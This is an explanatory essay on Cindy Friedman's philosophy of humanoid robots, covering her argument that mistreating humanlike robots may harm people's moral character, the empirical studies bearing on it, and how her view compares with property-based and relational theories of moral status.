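# Cindy Friedman on relations and the moral consideration of robots

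## Who Cindy Friedman is and what she means by relations

Cindy Friedman is a philosopher who writes on the ethics of humanoid robots, which are designed to look and behave like humans. She received her doctorate from Utrecht University in March 2025 with the thesis *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots*. Friedman argues that people have moral reasons to treat humanlike robots well, whether or not the robots are conscious. These reasons come from how people relate to robots and how those relations affect the people in them.

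Much of the literature on robot ethics is about whether to class robots as tools, persons, moral subjects or legal subjects, and philosophers disagree about what would settle the matter. In *Artefacts of Change*, Friedman (2025) sorts the proposals by the test they apply. Some philosophers ask whether a robot has the relevant mental capacities, such as consciousness or sentience (the capacity to feel). Others ask how people perceive the robot and relate to it. She also lists combining the two tests as an option. Friedman herself mostly asks how people should treat robots while that dispute remains open.

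### The basic terms

One of Friedman's recurring examples is Sophia, a robot made by Hanson Robotics. Sophia has a humanlike face that moves, and the back of its head is transparent, so its electronics show. It can answer people in conversation and, according to its maker, recognise faces, emotional expressions and hand gestures. Friedman (2022) recounts in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* that Saudi Arabia gave Sophia honorary citizenship in 2017, and that the robot appeared at a United Nations meeting and at the Munich Security Conference the same year. Nyholm, Friedman and colleagues (2023) report in *Social Robots and Society* that critics called the publicity deceptive because it made the robot's artificial intelligence look much more advanced than it was.

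Suppose a visitor to an exhibition slaps the robot Sophia across the face. The visitor is a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and whom others can hold responsible for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so they owe it something for its own sake. A child, for example, is a moral patient. Whether a robot can be one is disputed, but Friedman thinks present robots are not, because they cannot feel what it is like to undergo such treatment. Many onlookers would probably still wince and respond as if the slap had wronged Sophia. Their response makes Sophia a perceived moral patient, regardless of whether it feels anything.

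Something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right; some authors call this "moral standing". Moral consideration is broader. People give something moral consideration when they take it into account in deciding how to act, whether for its own sake or for someone else's. The visitor might hold back because children are watching, or because they don't want to become the sort of person who hits things that look human. Sophia would then receive moral consideration without having moral status. Friedman mostly defends this kind of consideration.

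Agency and patiency need not go together. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Nyholm and colleagues cite, holds that robots can be moral agents but not moral patients. Friedman is more sceptical about robots' agency. In the 2022 paper she follows Peter Asaro in holding that full moral agency would require consciousness, self-awareness and the ability to evaluate one's own ethical system, and she concludes that no current robot qualifies.

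To anthropomorphise is to attribute human characteristics to something that is not human, as a child does when saying that a teddy bear is sad. Psychologists usually explain the habit as an evolved one that helped early humans tell friends from enemies and notice predators. Scholars long treated it as a mistake, but designers of social robots (robots that interact with people socially) rely on it to make the interaction easier. The important point for Friedman is that knowing better does not stop people from doing it. People who talk to Sophia know they are talking to a machine, but they still respond to it much as they would to a person.

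She also holds that the response grows stronger the more humanlike the robot looks and behaves. This is an empirical premise, and a well-known hypothesis contradicts it. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that highly realistic robots would cause unease or revulsion, an effect now known as the "uncanny valley". If Mori were right about most people, a very humanlike body would weaken the relation that concerns Friedman. She replies in a footnote that studies of the effect have been inconsistent and that exposure may reduce it over time. Her reply keeps the premise plausible but does little to establish it.

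Not every social robot is a humanoid, and the boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests. Friedman borrows from Sven Nyholm a spectrum that runs from vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars to Sophia. Her 2022 paper places Pepper, a shiny white robot with a face, arms and a torso, in the middle of the spectrum and outside her topic, while the 2023 chapter counts it as a stylised humanoid. The difference is partly a matter of labelling, but it affects how far her conclusions reach. They apply first to robots at the realistic end of the spectrum. They would hold in a weaker form for Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, since people bond with it too but relate to it in a less realistically human way.

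### Her work from 2020 to 2025

The earliest publication Utrecht University lists for Friedman is a conference paper, *Human-robot moral relations* (2020). In it, she considers who the moral patient is when a person deals with a robot. She describes three ways a human can be the patient: a person can act on another person through a robot, a robot's behaviour can affect a person, and a person can be the patient of their own actions towards a robot. She concentrates on the third, in which whoever mistreats a robot is both the agent and the one who may suffer moral harm. Robots themselves are "no more than perceived moral patients". Friedman presents the approach as a way around debates about robot consciousness, which she thinks often slow down discussion of problems that are already urgent.

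Her doctoral project was part of the Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies programme. According to 4TU's profile page *Cindy Friedman*, seven Dutch academic institutions began this ten-year programme in January 2020. The project was to centre on humanity, according to a vacancy notice that ISPR (2020) circulated under the heading *Job*. Its questions included what happens to "the moral importance of humanity as an end in itself" once machines look and behave like humans, and whether people should then reassess the ethical uniqueness they associate with being human.

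Friedman published several pieces while she worked on the thesis. The 2022 paper on replacing human relations draws on ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition in which a person becomes fully human, in a moral sense, through relations with other people. She argues that relations with robots could not do the same for a person. She also wrote a chapter that year with Nyholm and Lily Frank on emotional embodiment in humanoid sex and love robots. In *Granting negative rights to humanoid robots* (2022), written for that year's Robophilosophy conference, she argues that robots should have rights against interference, such as freedom from violence, chiefly to protect the moral character of human society.

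The 2023 chapter, *Social Robots and Society*, has ten authors and is mostly a survey of how social robots unsettle existing practices and concepts, and of the main positions on whether a robot can be a moral patient. Friedman wrote about responsibility gaps for Gunkel's *Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. These are cases in which a machine causes harm and it seems unfair to hold any human responsible. This topic concerns agency and blame, and is somewhat separate from her work on how people should treat robots.

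*Artefacts of Change* appeared on 28 March 2025, a week after the date of the thesis. In it Friedman asks what humanoid robots change besides people's classifications. She starts from post-phenomenology, a school in the philosophy of technology that holds that devices shape how their users experience the world. People who wear a wristwatch experience time through it, and eyeglasses become part of how the wearer sees. Friedman applies this idea to people's relations with technology, with other people, and with themselves. The paper also lists a forthcoming chapter by Nyholm and Friedman on the choice between property-based and relational theories.

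Friedman's thesis, *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots*, is a collection of papers. In the abstract, she asks how relating to humanoid robots as if they were human affects people's interactions with them, how it affects the people themselves, and how the answers can guide decisions about making and deploying such robots. The emphasis has shifted from the vacancy notice, whose main subject was the moral status of humanity. Her guiding questions concern the act of relating and its effects, and include neither the moral status of humanity nor that of robots. She concludes that society should not be quick to integrate humanoid robots before it has dealt with the ethical concerns they raise.

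### What "relational" can mean

Writers in this field use "relational" for several independent claims, and it is easy to move from one to another without noticing.

One claim is that relations give a robot moral status. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have developed this position, often called the relational turn. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) present it as a step beyond the "properties approach", which bases moral standing on what a being is like in itself. They focus on interactions, relationships and context.

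Another claim is that relations with robots change the habits, character and self-understanding of the people in them. Someone can accept this and still believe that robots have no moral status.

The claim that relations with other people make us moral is different again. The relations that matter here are between human beings, so a robot at most plays no part in them or takes time away from them.

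If a family has lived with a robot like Sophia for ten years and now wants to scrap it, the moral questions depend on what relations do. If relations confer moral status, the shared years may have made scrapping the robot a wrong to it. If relations with robots change people, we would ask how ten years with an obliging machine have affected the family's patience with each other, and how scrapping it would affect them. If relations with other people make us moral, we would ask how often the family still sees its neighbours.

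In the 2020 paper, Friedman explicitly rules out the idea that relations give robots moral status, and in *Artefacts of Change* she repeats that current robots are not real moral patients. She adds that some philosophers would give weight to a robot's behaviour whatever goes on inside it, but she does not adopt this view.

Two passages make her position look closer to Gunkel's than it is. In the abstract of the paper on negative rights, Friedman recommends such rights for people's sake and "not necessarily only" for the robots' sake, which leaves room for reasons that concern the robots themselves. In *Artefacts of Change*, she cites that paper beside works by Gunkel and by Kate Darling, a researcher on human-robot interaction, as examples of the view that people's tendency to anthropomorphise robots is a reason to treat them well and protect them by law. The three authors agree that robots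 should be protected, but they may not agree on why.

Friedman argues in nearly all her work that relations with robots change people, and *Artefacts of Change* applies this claim most broadly. People have usually regarded machines only as instruments, but they perceive a humanoid robot as more than a tool and less than a human, which leads them to think that a technology might be an end in itself. This perception does not change the robot's actual status. Relations between people may suffer if robots replace human company or if users lose practice in being patient. Robots may also change how people see themselves. People may look for another trait that sets humanity apart from a machine that looks and behaves like a human. Or they may come to think of themselves as mechanisms, much as scientists who studied rats to understand human nature applied their findings to humans.

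Friedman argues by analogy and example that these changes are possible, with some support from research on how people respond to robots. She does not measure how common they are, and she leaves open whether they are good or bad overall. Like Darling, she suggests that feeling for a robot may simply show an instinct to be kind.

Friedman's claim that relations with other people make us moral comes from her ubuntu paper and depends on ubuntu, which she says she will take as her starting point and neither defend nor criticise. Readers who do not accept ubuntu would need a separate argument for her conclusion.

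For these reasons, "relations instead of properties" is a poor summary of Friedman's view unless it is qualified, because her arguments still rely a good deal on properties. She denies that present robots are moral patients because they lack the capacity to feel. In the ubuntu paper, she denies that a person and a robot can have a reciprocal relationship because the robot can imitate care but cannot care. Relations explain why people should give robots moral consideration even though robots lack these capacities, but whether someone has wronged the robot itself still depends on the capacities. A robot that could feel would therefore raise the question of moral patiency again, and Friedman sets that case aside by restricting her argument to the robots that exist now.

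## How mistreating a robot may harm the person who does it

People regularly mistreat robots. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, mention several cases: someone in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot; a drunk man assaulted a security robot in a Californian car park; and people kicked and obstructed Robovie, a robot that worked in schools and shopping malls. If these robots feel nothing, it is not obvious that anyone did wrong beyond damaging property. The philosopher Vincent Müller, whose view Nyholm and colleagues describe, holds that someone who mistreats a robot may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the robot, any more than they could wrong a pencil or a toaster. Friedman agrees that present robots suffer no wrong, but she looks for harm to the person who mistreats them.

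### Three ways to be the patient

Suppose a man uses a walking stick to beat the humanoid care robot in his mother's flat. She depends on the robot and is fond of it. The beating can illustrate all three ways in which, according to Friedman, a human can be the moral patient when a robot is involved.

One person may act on another through the robot. If the man beats it to frighten his mother, she is the moral patient. This kind of wrong is familiar, since people also smash furniture to intimidate each other.

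A human may also be the patient of a robot's action, for example if the robot grabs the stick and hits the man, or falls on his mother. Friedman doubts that any current robot is a full moral agent, so it would be hard to blame the robot. Any blame would have to go to a human, such as the man himself or the manufacturer.

A human may be the moral patient of his own action towards a robot. Suppose a man beats his own robot alone in a locked garage, and it does not hit back. He has wronged no other owner and frightened nobody, but Friedman argues that he may still be a moral patient, because treating the robot this way may harm him morally.

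Friedman calls this a unique moral relation between humans and social robots. The structure is not entirely new, because a man who beats a dog may also damage his own character. But the dog can suffer, so it is a moral patient too. When someone mistreats a robot that cannot feel, that person is the only actual moral patient.

### The argument in steps

Friedman's argument rests on two premises, one about perception and one about moral harm. With the connecting steps filled in, it runs as follows:

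1. People perceive social robots as conscious, so they respond to them as if they could be wronged.
2. A person who treats such a robot immorally may suffer moral harm as a result.
3. That person is the moral agent of the act.
4. Someone who may suffer moral harm from an act is a moral patient of that act.
5. So a person who mistreats a robot is both the agent and a patient of the same act.
6. None of this requires the robot to be conscious, so the robot is no more than a perceived moral patient.
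7. People have a moral reason to avoid moral harm to themselves, so they have a moral reason not to mistreat robots.

"Moral harm" here means damage to a person's character, for example becoming less compassionate. It differs from a bruised hand or a bad conscience.

"Immorally" in step 2 is better read as "in a way that would be immoral if the robot were what it appears to be". The man keeps hitting something that looks and sounds like a person in pain. On this reading, the premise is a claim about what such behaviour does to people, which evidence could support or undermine. The literal reading is harder to defend if the robot cannot be wronged. Beating it might still be immoral because it harms the man's character, but it would then be circular to say that it harms his character because it is immoral.

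Step 4 is also open to dispute, because it requires that people can wrong themselves, which some philosophers deny. They argue that if I have an obligation to myself, I can release myself from it whenever I like, so it doesn't really bind me. Someone who accepts this could still agree that the man in the garage is making himself worse, but would call it foolish rather than wrong. Friedman's later argument is less vulnerable to this objection, because it also counts the harm to everyone else.

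### From one person's character to society

In *Granting negative rights to humanoid robots*, Friedman argues that immoral treatment of humanlike robots may damage "our own moral fibre" and that of society, because people relate to these robots in a humanlike way. Rights that inhibit such treatment would therefore protect society from moral degradation. The rights she mentions include freedom from violence and freedom from discrimination.

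The move from the individual to society matters because many people think the law should leave adults alone when they harm only themselves. The man in the garage could say that his character is his own business. His case would be weaker if many people behaved as he does and became harsher towards their families and colleagues, or if children grew up watching them. But the argument then depends on more facts. Mistreating robots would have to make enough people worse to matter, and the change would have to affect how they treat others.

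Friedman writes that people should "at least" grant robots negative rights, so she does not rule out others. Her argument supports rights against interference more than rights to receive something, because the supposed harm comes from treating a robot cruelly, and people can avoid that by leaving the robot alone. A right to repairs, electricity or a vote would need a different justification, since people can refuse a robot these things without being cruel to it.

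Many teenagers seem to make a similar distinction. Bartneck and Keijsers describe an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which children interacted with Robovie before an adult shut it in a closet over its protests. A little over half of the 15-year-olds objected to hurting Robovie, whether by shutting it away or by crushing it once nobody needed it. The vast majority did not think it should be paid or allowed to vote, and fewer than one in ten objected to owning and selling it. A law based on this distinction would at least make sense to many people, though the teenagers' opinions do not show that the distinction is right.

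Freedom from discrimination fits the argument less easily than freedom from violence. Beating a humanoid robot closely resembles beating a person, but refusing a robot a seat on a full bus may only reflect the belief that people need the seats more. Friedman would have to show that excluding robots makes people more willing to exclude each other.

A thing can also be protected without having rights, as when a city forbids people to deface a statue for the sake of the city's residents. If robots are to be protected for the sake of human character, a ban on cruelty to them might serve that purpose as well as rights would. Calling the protection a right may express more clearly how seriously society takes the matter, but the argument from moral fibre does not by itself require it.

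### Whether people see robots as moral patients

Step 1 is a claim about perception. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* uses levels of description to explain how perception and fact can differ here. At the level of someone dealing with a robot that protests and shows distress, the paper treats the robot as something people can harm. At a deeper level, the robot is not a moral patient, because current robots cannot feel pain. Friedman's argument requires people to respond to the robot as something they can harm even when they know it cannot feel pain.

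The communication researcher Jaime Banks studied such responses by asking people for stories. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021), she defines a perceived moral patient as something that an observer sees as able to benefit or suffer through others' actions. This is a weaker requirement than Friedman's perceived consciousness. In her online survey, United States residents each watched a video of a robot called Ray. Banks then asked for short stories about a human treating Ray in ways drawn from six pairs of opposites, such as care or harm and fairness or unfairness.

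The participants had little experience with social robots but wrote detailed stories. In the harm stories, Banks counted 131 mentions of physical attacks and 54 of verbal ones, such as calling Ray a can opener. In one story about unfairness, a party of four that includes Ray arrives at a deli, and the hostess says they must mean three. Other participants imagined Ray losing its place in a queue or being treated in a way that voided its warranty.

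The stories show that people can easily imagine a robot as a victim, but they are weaker evidence that people believe robots are victims. Someone can write about a sad teddy bear without believing that teddy bears have feelings. The prompt for the harm stories also already mentioned disregard for Ray's "physical, mental or emotional well-being", and Banks left out responses that entirely rejected the prompt's premise.

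When asked more directly, people rank robots low. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes work by Pauketat and Anthis on the "moral circle", the boundary around the beings that people think deserve moral concern. Their participants placed robots and artificial intelligence at its fringes, further from the centre than apple trees and murderers. People may wince when someone hits a robot and still give it almost no moral weight on reflection. Friedman's argument is compatible with this because it depends only on the immediate reaction, but step 1 is then a claim about immediate reactions, not considered beliefs.

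Bartneck and Keijsers compared human and robot victims more directly. They used a film by the company Corridor Digital in which people abuse an Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. The company had filmed a human actor and replaced him with a computer-generated Atlas, so the researchers could show the same abuse with either victim. Each participant watched 16 clips of either the human or the robot. In the first 14, people insulted, kicked, taunted or shot at the victim, and in the last two the victim fought back. Participants rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required".

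The analysis covered 127 people. The average rating for the abuse was 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that the participants considered abusing the robot as immoral as abusing the human.

This goes somewhat beyond the data. A study of this size can miss a modest difference. The researchers had also removed 39 people who found the clips unrealistic or had seen them before, and these people were less inclined to anthropomorphise. With everyone included, the ratings were 2.41 for the human and 2.61 for the robot, a difference close to the usual threshold for significance. Nobody had told the participants whether the robot could feel pain.

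It is also unclear why the ratings were so similar. People may have seen the robot as humanlike, or they may have disapproved of bullying whoever the victim was. Only the first explanation supports step 1. Bartneck and Keijsers favour it because participants did distinguish between human and robot when the victim fought back, rating the fighting back 3.74 for the human and 2.99 for the robot. But someone could condemn all bullying on principle and still find a robot that hits people more frightening than a man who does the same. Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that fear may have played a part.

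### Whether humanlike form matters

In the abstract of her thesis, Friedman writes that people relate to humanoid robots as human "far more so than with any other type of robotic technology". She infers that some ethical implications are unique to humanoids. Several studies support her claim about how people respond. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) cites research in which people showed more empathy, protectiveness and moral concern toward robots with more humanlike features. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports a comparison in which people showed more concern for humanlike robots than for animal-like ones.

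*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) used a survey and physiological measurements to examine how people respond to the abuse of robots. Its results suggest that the uncanny valley, the unease people may feel towards very humanlike robots, strengthens the impulse to protect a robot rather than weakening moral concern.

A reanalysis of the stories about Ray points to the opposite conclusion. The original survey used three robots: one with a humanlike body and a projected female face, a six-legged one shaped like a spider, and a one-eyed machine that stood still. In *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, Banks (2025) compared 1,395 stories by 465 respondents, looking for 36 forms of moral or immoral treatment. She found that the robot's shape mostly made no difference. The two exceptions were both in stories about liberty. People were most likely to write about giving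 way to the robot when it looked like a spider, perhaps because they wanted to keep their distance, and about designing the robot to be free when it looked human.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The reanalysis recorded whether a kind of treatment appeared in a story, not how strongly the writer felt about it. A person can imagine someone kicking a spider-shaped robot yet be far more upset at the thought of someone kicking Sophia. All three robots also introduced themselves in the same words and female voice, so even the spider behaved partly like a human. In *Artefacts of Change*, Friedman attributes the realistic response to humanlike behaviour and appearance together, but the survey varied only appearance.

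Still, the findings count against the idea that this kind of moral concern is unique to humanoids. So does the public reaction to a 2015 video in which Boston Dynamics employees kicked Spot, a four-legged robot, to show how well it kept its balance. Many commenters found the kicks abusive, and the company later added a disclaimer to its videos saying that such treatment does not harm the robot. If Friedman's argument works for humanoid robots, it probably works to some degree for robot dogs too. A humanlike form would then strengthen a robot's claim to protection, but robots without it would still have some claim.

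### Whether cruelty to robots carries over to people

The studies above concern how people see robots and judge the abuse of them. None tests whether people who mistreat robots go on to treat other people worse, so direct evidence for step 2 is missing. Friedman writes that mistreatment "may" harm people morally, and Bartneck and Keijsers write that abusing robots "might encourage" similar treatment of humans.

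A proper test of whether mistreating robots makes people treat others worse would be difficult. Researchers would have to assign some people at random to mistreat a robot and then observe how they treated others, preferably for months. Bartneck and Keijsers explain why even the first step is hard. An ethics board may refuse permission, advanced robots are expensive to break, and people tend to behave well when researchers are watching. If researchers order participants to destroy a robot, they may be measuring obedience. Observing people in daily life would not show whether mistreating robots had changed them, because those who are cruel to both robots and people may have been cruel to begin with.

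A further problem is that the people most likely to beat a robot may be those who see it as only a machine. Banks cites a 2018 experiment by Keijsers and Bartneck in which people were more verbally aggressive towards a robot when they thought it had less of a mind. If moral harm depends on perceiving the robot as conscious, as step 1 suggests, people who see only a machine would be the least likely to suffer it.

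Friedman could reply that people who abuse other humans also often deny that their victims have feelings that matter. The man in the garage may be harmed by getting practice in ignoring cries and flinching. This reply is plausible, but it changes the argument, because the harm would no longer depend on the man seeing the robot as conscious while he hits it. He would only need to suppress his response to its cries and flinching.

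### Kant's dog and Sparrow's asymmetry

Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about animals. He believed that people have no duties to animals themselves. On his view, a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does not wrong the dog, but he damages the humanity he ought to show other people, because those who are cruel to animals become hard towards humans too. Friedman credits Anne Gerdes and Kate Darling with applying this idea to robots. In one way it suits robots better than animals, because people probably have no duties to a present-day robot itself, whereas most people today think Kant was wrong about the dog, which can suffer.

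The analogy is weaker in another way, because a man who keeps hitting a robot learns to ignore a recording rather than the real pain of a yelping dog. Supporters of the argument can answer that the two sound alike, and that hitting either one dulls the response to that sound. But people can also learn to respond differently to real and simulated pain. Actors who pretend to stab each other on stage every night, for example, do not seem to become indifferent to stabbings. Humanlike form may matter more here than it did in the stories about Ray, because the more a robot's cries and movements resemble a person's, the harder it may be to respond to the two differently.

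The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues from virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character traits it expresses or develops. As Nyholm and colleagues report, he thinks that cruelty to a robot, such as kicking a robot dog, can reflect badly on a person, but that kindness to a robot cannot reflect well on anyone. One possible explanation is that kindness has to benefit someone, and a robot that feels nothing cannot benefit. Cruelty does not seem to require a victim who suffers, because a man who enjoys the thought of causing pain has a nasty trait even if he is mistaken about the pain.

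Sparrow's view could support Friedman in two ways. If kicking robots makes people crueller, his argument is another version of step 2 and needs the same missing evidence. If kicking robots only expresses cruelty, that evidence is unnecessary, but the kick then reveals a fault the person already had, and it is no longer clear that kicking the robot harms them. Friedman describes Sparrow as holding that immoral treatment of robots would damage our moral character. She needs this first version, which is also the harder one to establish.

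In a 2021 reply to Sparrow, Coeckelbergh disputes the asymmetry. There is good reason to doubt it if the argument is about habits. If people become crueller by practising on robots, it is hard to see why they could not become gentler in the same way. A child who learns to be careful with a robot dog may be more careful with a real one. Sparrow can reply that gentle habits are not yet virtue, because a virtuous person also understands who needs kindness and who doesn't. That seems right about virtue, but a society worried about its members' morals might be content with gentle habits.

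Friedman is cautious about concluding that kindness to robots is good for people, because a loving relationship with a robot brings back other worries, such as losing patience with less obliging humans. Her case for negative rights does not depend on whether kindness is good for people, because such rights require only that people refrain from mistreating robots.

If humanlike robots tempt people into behaviour that damages their character, one way to prevent the damage is not to build such robots. This is awkward for anyone who would give these robots rights for the sake of human character, because the same concern is some reason to resist making them. Friedman's call for caution before society integrates humanoids is consistent with such resistance. Nyholm goes further and thinks that people should avoid creating humanoid robots unless they bring a clear and morally significant benefit,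 for example in therapy. The stories about Ray suggest that a less humanlike body may not be enough to prevent the damage. People imagined much the same wrongs against a talking spider, so designers might have to give up the voice as well.

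## Whether robots' properties or our relations with them should decide

Friedman's argument gives people a reason not to beat a robot even if nobody can wrong the robot itself. Many philosophers would rather settle whether people can wrong a robot, and they disagree about what the answer depends on.

In 2014 Sony announced that it would stop supporting older models of AIBO, a robot dog that could wag its tail and dance. Some owners took this to mean that their pets would die, and Nyholm and colleagues report that the dogs received funerals. One could think that Sony wronged the dogs, wronged only their owners, or did nothing wrong.

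### The argument from properties

On a property-based theory, whether Sony wronged the dogs depends on what an AIBO is like in itself. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set out the usual reasoning in three steps:

1. Some property, such as sentience, is sufficient for moral status.
2. A particular being has that property.
3. So that being has moral status.

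This argument can show that a being has moral status but can't rule it out, because if sentience is merely sufficient, an AIBO without sentience might still qualify in some other way. Excluding robots requires the stronger premise that the property is necessary. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, reconstructs the standard argument against robot rights as follows: robots have rights only if they meet certain requirements, they don't meet them, and so they have no rights. On this view, Sony could not have wronged the dogs, though it may have owed something to the people who loved them.

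The conclusion is about present robots. According to Nyholm and colleagues, Thomas Metzinger, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think that people could build robots with consciousness or feelings and should give such robots moral consideration.

Property-based theories explain well why it is wrong to hurt a stray dog, whose pain counts even if no human has a relationship with it. But their defenders disagree about which property matters. Peter Singer chooses sentience, because a being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. Tom Regan asks whether an animal is the "subject of a life", with wants, memories and expectations of its own. *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022) bases moral status on interests and distinguishes consciousness from sentience. A robot might conceivably see colours without feeling pleasure or pain, and it is then unclear whether anything could go well or badly for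 it.

*On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) defends the property-based approach and emphasises the cognitive qualities of rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. A machine that reasons well but feels nothing might have a claim to moral consideration by this standard, but would have none by Singer's. Demanding standards risk excluding some human beings, since babies are not rational and people reason little while asleep, but less demanding standards would include more machines.

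Even if everyone agreed that sentience decides moral status, they would still have to find out which robots are sentient. Nobody can observe another mind directly, so people judge by behaviour. John Danaher defends this approach as "ethical behaviourism" in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*. He argues that a robot can have significant moral status if it behaves roughly like a being that has that status.

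Müller objects that good evidence for a belief does not make the belief true. A robot may walk, swim and quack like a duck because somebody designed it to make us believe that it has a duck's moral status. Danaher could answer that we have only behaviour to judge ducks by as well, but behaviour is not our only evidence, since ducks also have nervous systems like ours and share a long evolutionary history with us. Behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling in a machine designed to imitate that behaviour.

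Müller also points out that in real AI there is typically no individual that could have moral status. If one program controlled a thousand identical robot dogs, for example, it would be hard to say whether there was one candidate or a thousand.

### Coeckelbergh's and Gunkel's alternative

Coeckelbergh took difficulties like these as a reason to take a different approach. In *Robot rights? Towards a social-relational justification of moral consideration* (2010), he argues that we know a robot's features only as they appear to us, and that how they appear depends on who is looking, in what situation and in what kind of society. He concludes that people attribute moral consideration within social relations, and that it does not reside in the robot alone. In his view, a robot's features still count as reasons for moral consideration, but only as "features-as-experienced-by-us".

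Coeckelbergh therefore sees little point in asking what robots in general deserve. A robot in a nursing home and one on an assembly line might have the same computer, but the residents of the home experience theirs as a companion. The residents might then have some obligations towards it, weaker than those that go with human rights, and nobody could work these out before knowing how the residents relate to the robot. He recommends the same approach to animals. Before asking what kind of animal a pig is, he would compare how people relate to pigs in meat production with how they relate to their pets.

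Coeckelbergh's step from how we know robots to what moral status they have is doubtful. Engineers also know a bridge only as it appears to them, and they can still be wrong about whether it will hold. Similarly, there may be a fact about whether a robot feels, even though our access to robots is limited. Coeckelbergh's argument is more persuasive as advice for people who have to decide how to treat robots before they know whether robots feel.

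Emmanuel Levinas held that ethics begins in the encounter with another person, before any theory of what that person is. Gunkel extends this to artefacts, arguing that people first respond to something as someone who matters or as a mere thing, and only afterwards "find" in it the properties that justify their response. An AIBO's owner, for example, presumably grew fond of it without first testing it for sentience, and only later talked about its feelings.

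This is psychologically plausible, and Nyholm wrote in 2020 that Gunkel was probably right about it. But he denied that this makes mental properties unimportant in determining how we should treat others. A man who has always eaten fish may not claim that fish feel nothing until a guest challenges him. Evidence that fish feel pain would still count against his habit, even though he formed it before he found a reason for it.

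In their joint chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they always meant to keep properties, but to treat them as a result of social interactions instead of something that precedes them. Gunkel writes more about robots as a kind of "other", while Coeckelbergh has put less emphasis on machines and more on language. In his later work, Coeckelbergh argues that people help to create moral status by declaring it, much as other declarations create social facts.

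### Where Friedman stands

If someone tested the robot Sophia with a reliable detector of consciousness, a person who bases moral status on consciousness would wait for the result, but Gunkel would not. He would hold that the people in the room had already responded to Sophia and were responsible for how they did so.

Friedman would not need to wait either. Her argument is about what mistreating Sophia does to human beings, so a negative result would not affect it. For her, a positive result would give people an additional reason to treat Sophia well, one that concerns Sophia itself. Friedman sets the question of consciousness aside because she can give practical advice without answering it, whereas Gunkel denies that the question comes first.

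Someone can set consciousness aside without committing to either position. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a relational framework for moral standing without claiming that current AI systems are conscious. Its proposals include "relational impact assessments", with a sample assessment of a companion AI system already in use.

The table compares the positions on present robots.

| Position | What grounds moral consideration | For whose sake | Can people wrong the robot? | If robots became conscious |
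|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based theories | A property such as sentience | The robot's | No, if it lacks the property | It might gain moral status, depending on which property counts |
| Ethical behaviourism | Performance like that of a being with moral status | The robot's | Only if it performs well enough | Little would change unless its performance did |
| Relational turn | How people encounter it and respond | The robot's, within the relation | Possibly, depending on the relation | Nothing would follow automatically, but people might relate to it differently |
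| Friedman's argument | How mistreating something humanlike affects people | Human beings' | No | Her reasons would remain, and the question of wronging it would reopen |

Friedman's vocabulary also separates her from the relational turn. In *Artefacts of Change*, she denies that current robots are "*real* moral patients", because they cannot feel. She mentions that Coeckelbergh and Danaher might still consider a robot a moral patient "or, at least, a perceived moral patient". Coeckelbergh could hardly distinguish real patients from perceived ones in the same way, since he thinks that we only ever deal with a robot as we perceive it. By making this distinction, Friedman has already sided with the property-based theories on what it takes to wrong a robot.

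She cites this debate as evidence that humanoid robots are "conceptually disruptive", meaning they make people unsure when a concept such as "person" or "moral patient" applies. The 2023 chapter *Social Robots and Society* describes the same uncertainty as a case where no existing concept fits, or where conflicting ones fit about equally well. For example, an AIBO is a possession, but its owner may feel that "possession" leaves something out.

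The 2023 chapter sorts views about robots as moral patients by four questions. Three are about whether robots can have, imitate or represent morally relevant properties, and the fourth is about how people relate to robots. Danaher's view rests on imitation and Sparrow's on representation, since he thinks that kicking a robot dog can represent something cruel even if the dog feels nothing.

Nyholm drafted the section that contains this scheme, and Friedman was one of several people who contributed material to it. She drafted a different section, on the social effects of robots. The scheme is therefore weak evidence of how she would divide the field. Her argument does not fit the scheme well, because the scheme sorts reasons for regarding robots as moral patients, and she denies that present robots are moral patients. Her argument is closest to Sparrow's view.

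Friedman has also written a chapter with Nyholm on the choice between the two kinds of theory. In 2025 she listed it as forthcoming in *Relational Ethics*, edited by Gunkel and Abootaleb Safdari, and cited it as a source for the option of considering both properties and relations.

In his 2010 paper, Coeckelbergh warns against combining properties and relations. He criticises the philosopher Mary Anne Warren for adding relational criteria to a list of properties as if they were compatible, because in his view they rest on conflicting ideas of how individuals are related to society. His objection has less force if relations and properties answer different questions. Nyholm's remark about Gunkel suggests that relations explain how people come to see a mind in something, while properties help to determine how they ought to treat it. Friedman's own papers suggest that properties decide whether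 a robot can be a moral patient, and that relations give people reasons to treat it well even if it is not. Both divisions come from work that Nyholm and Friedman wrote separately, and their joint chapter may weigh the matter differently.

### Which criticisms of the relational turn reach her

Müller mainly objects that the relational turn is relativist. He reconstructs it as the inference that if I feel responsible for something, it has moral status. But he likes nice pencils and expects people to treat them with care, so by this reasoning pencils would have moral status too. He argues that the conclusion would be no better if a whole society worshipped pencils, and that we would not conclude that red-haired women lack moral status just because some society thinks they do.

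Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that moral status becomes a social fact within a community, so it does not vary with what one person wants. People have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. This answers the case of the lone pencil-lover but not that of the society, because a cruel hierarchy can also be a stable social fact. Because they want to criticise exclusion and domination, they need a standard other than what a community already recognises.

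Friedman draws a conclusion about people from the way they respond to Sophia, which is not the inference that Müller attacks. Her conclusion may be false, but a society could not make it true by agreeing on it.

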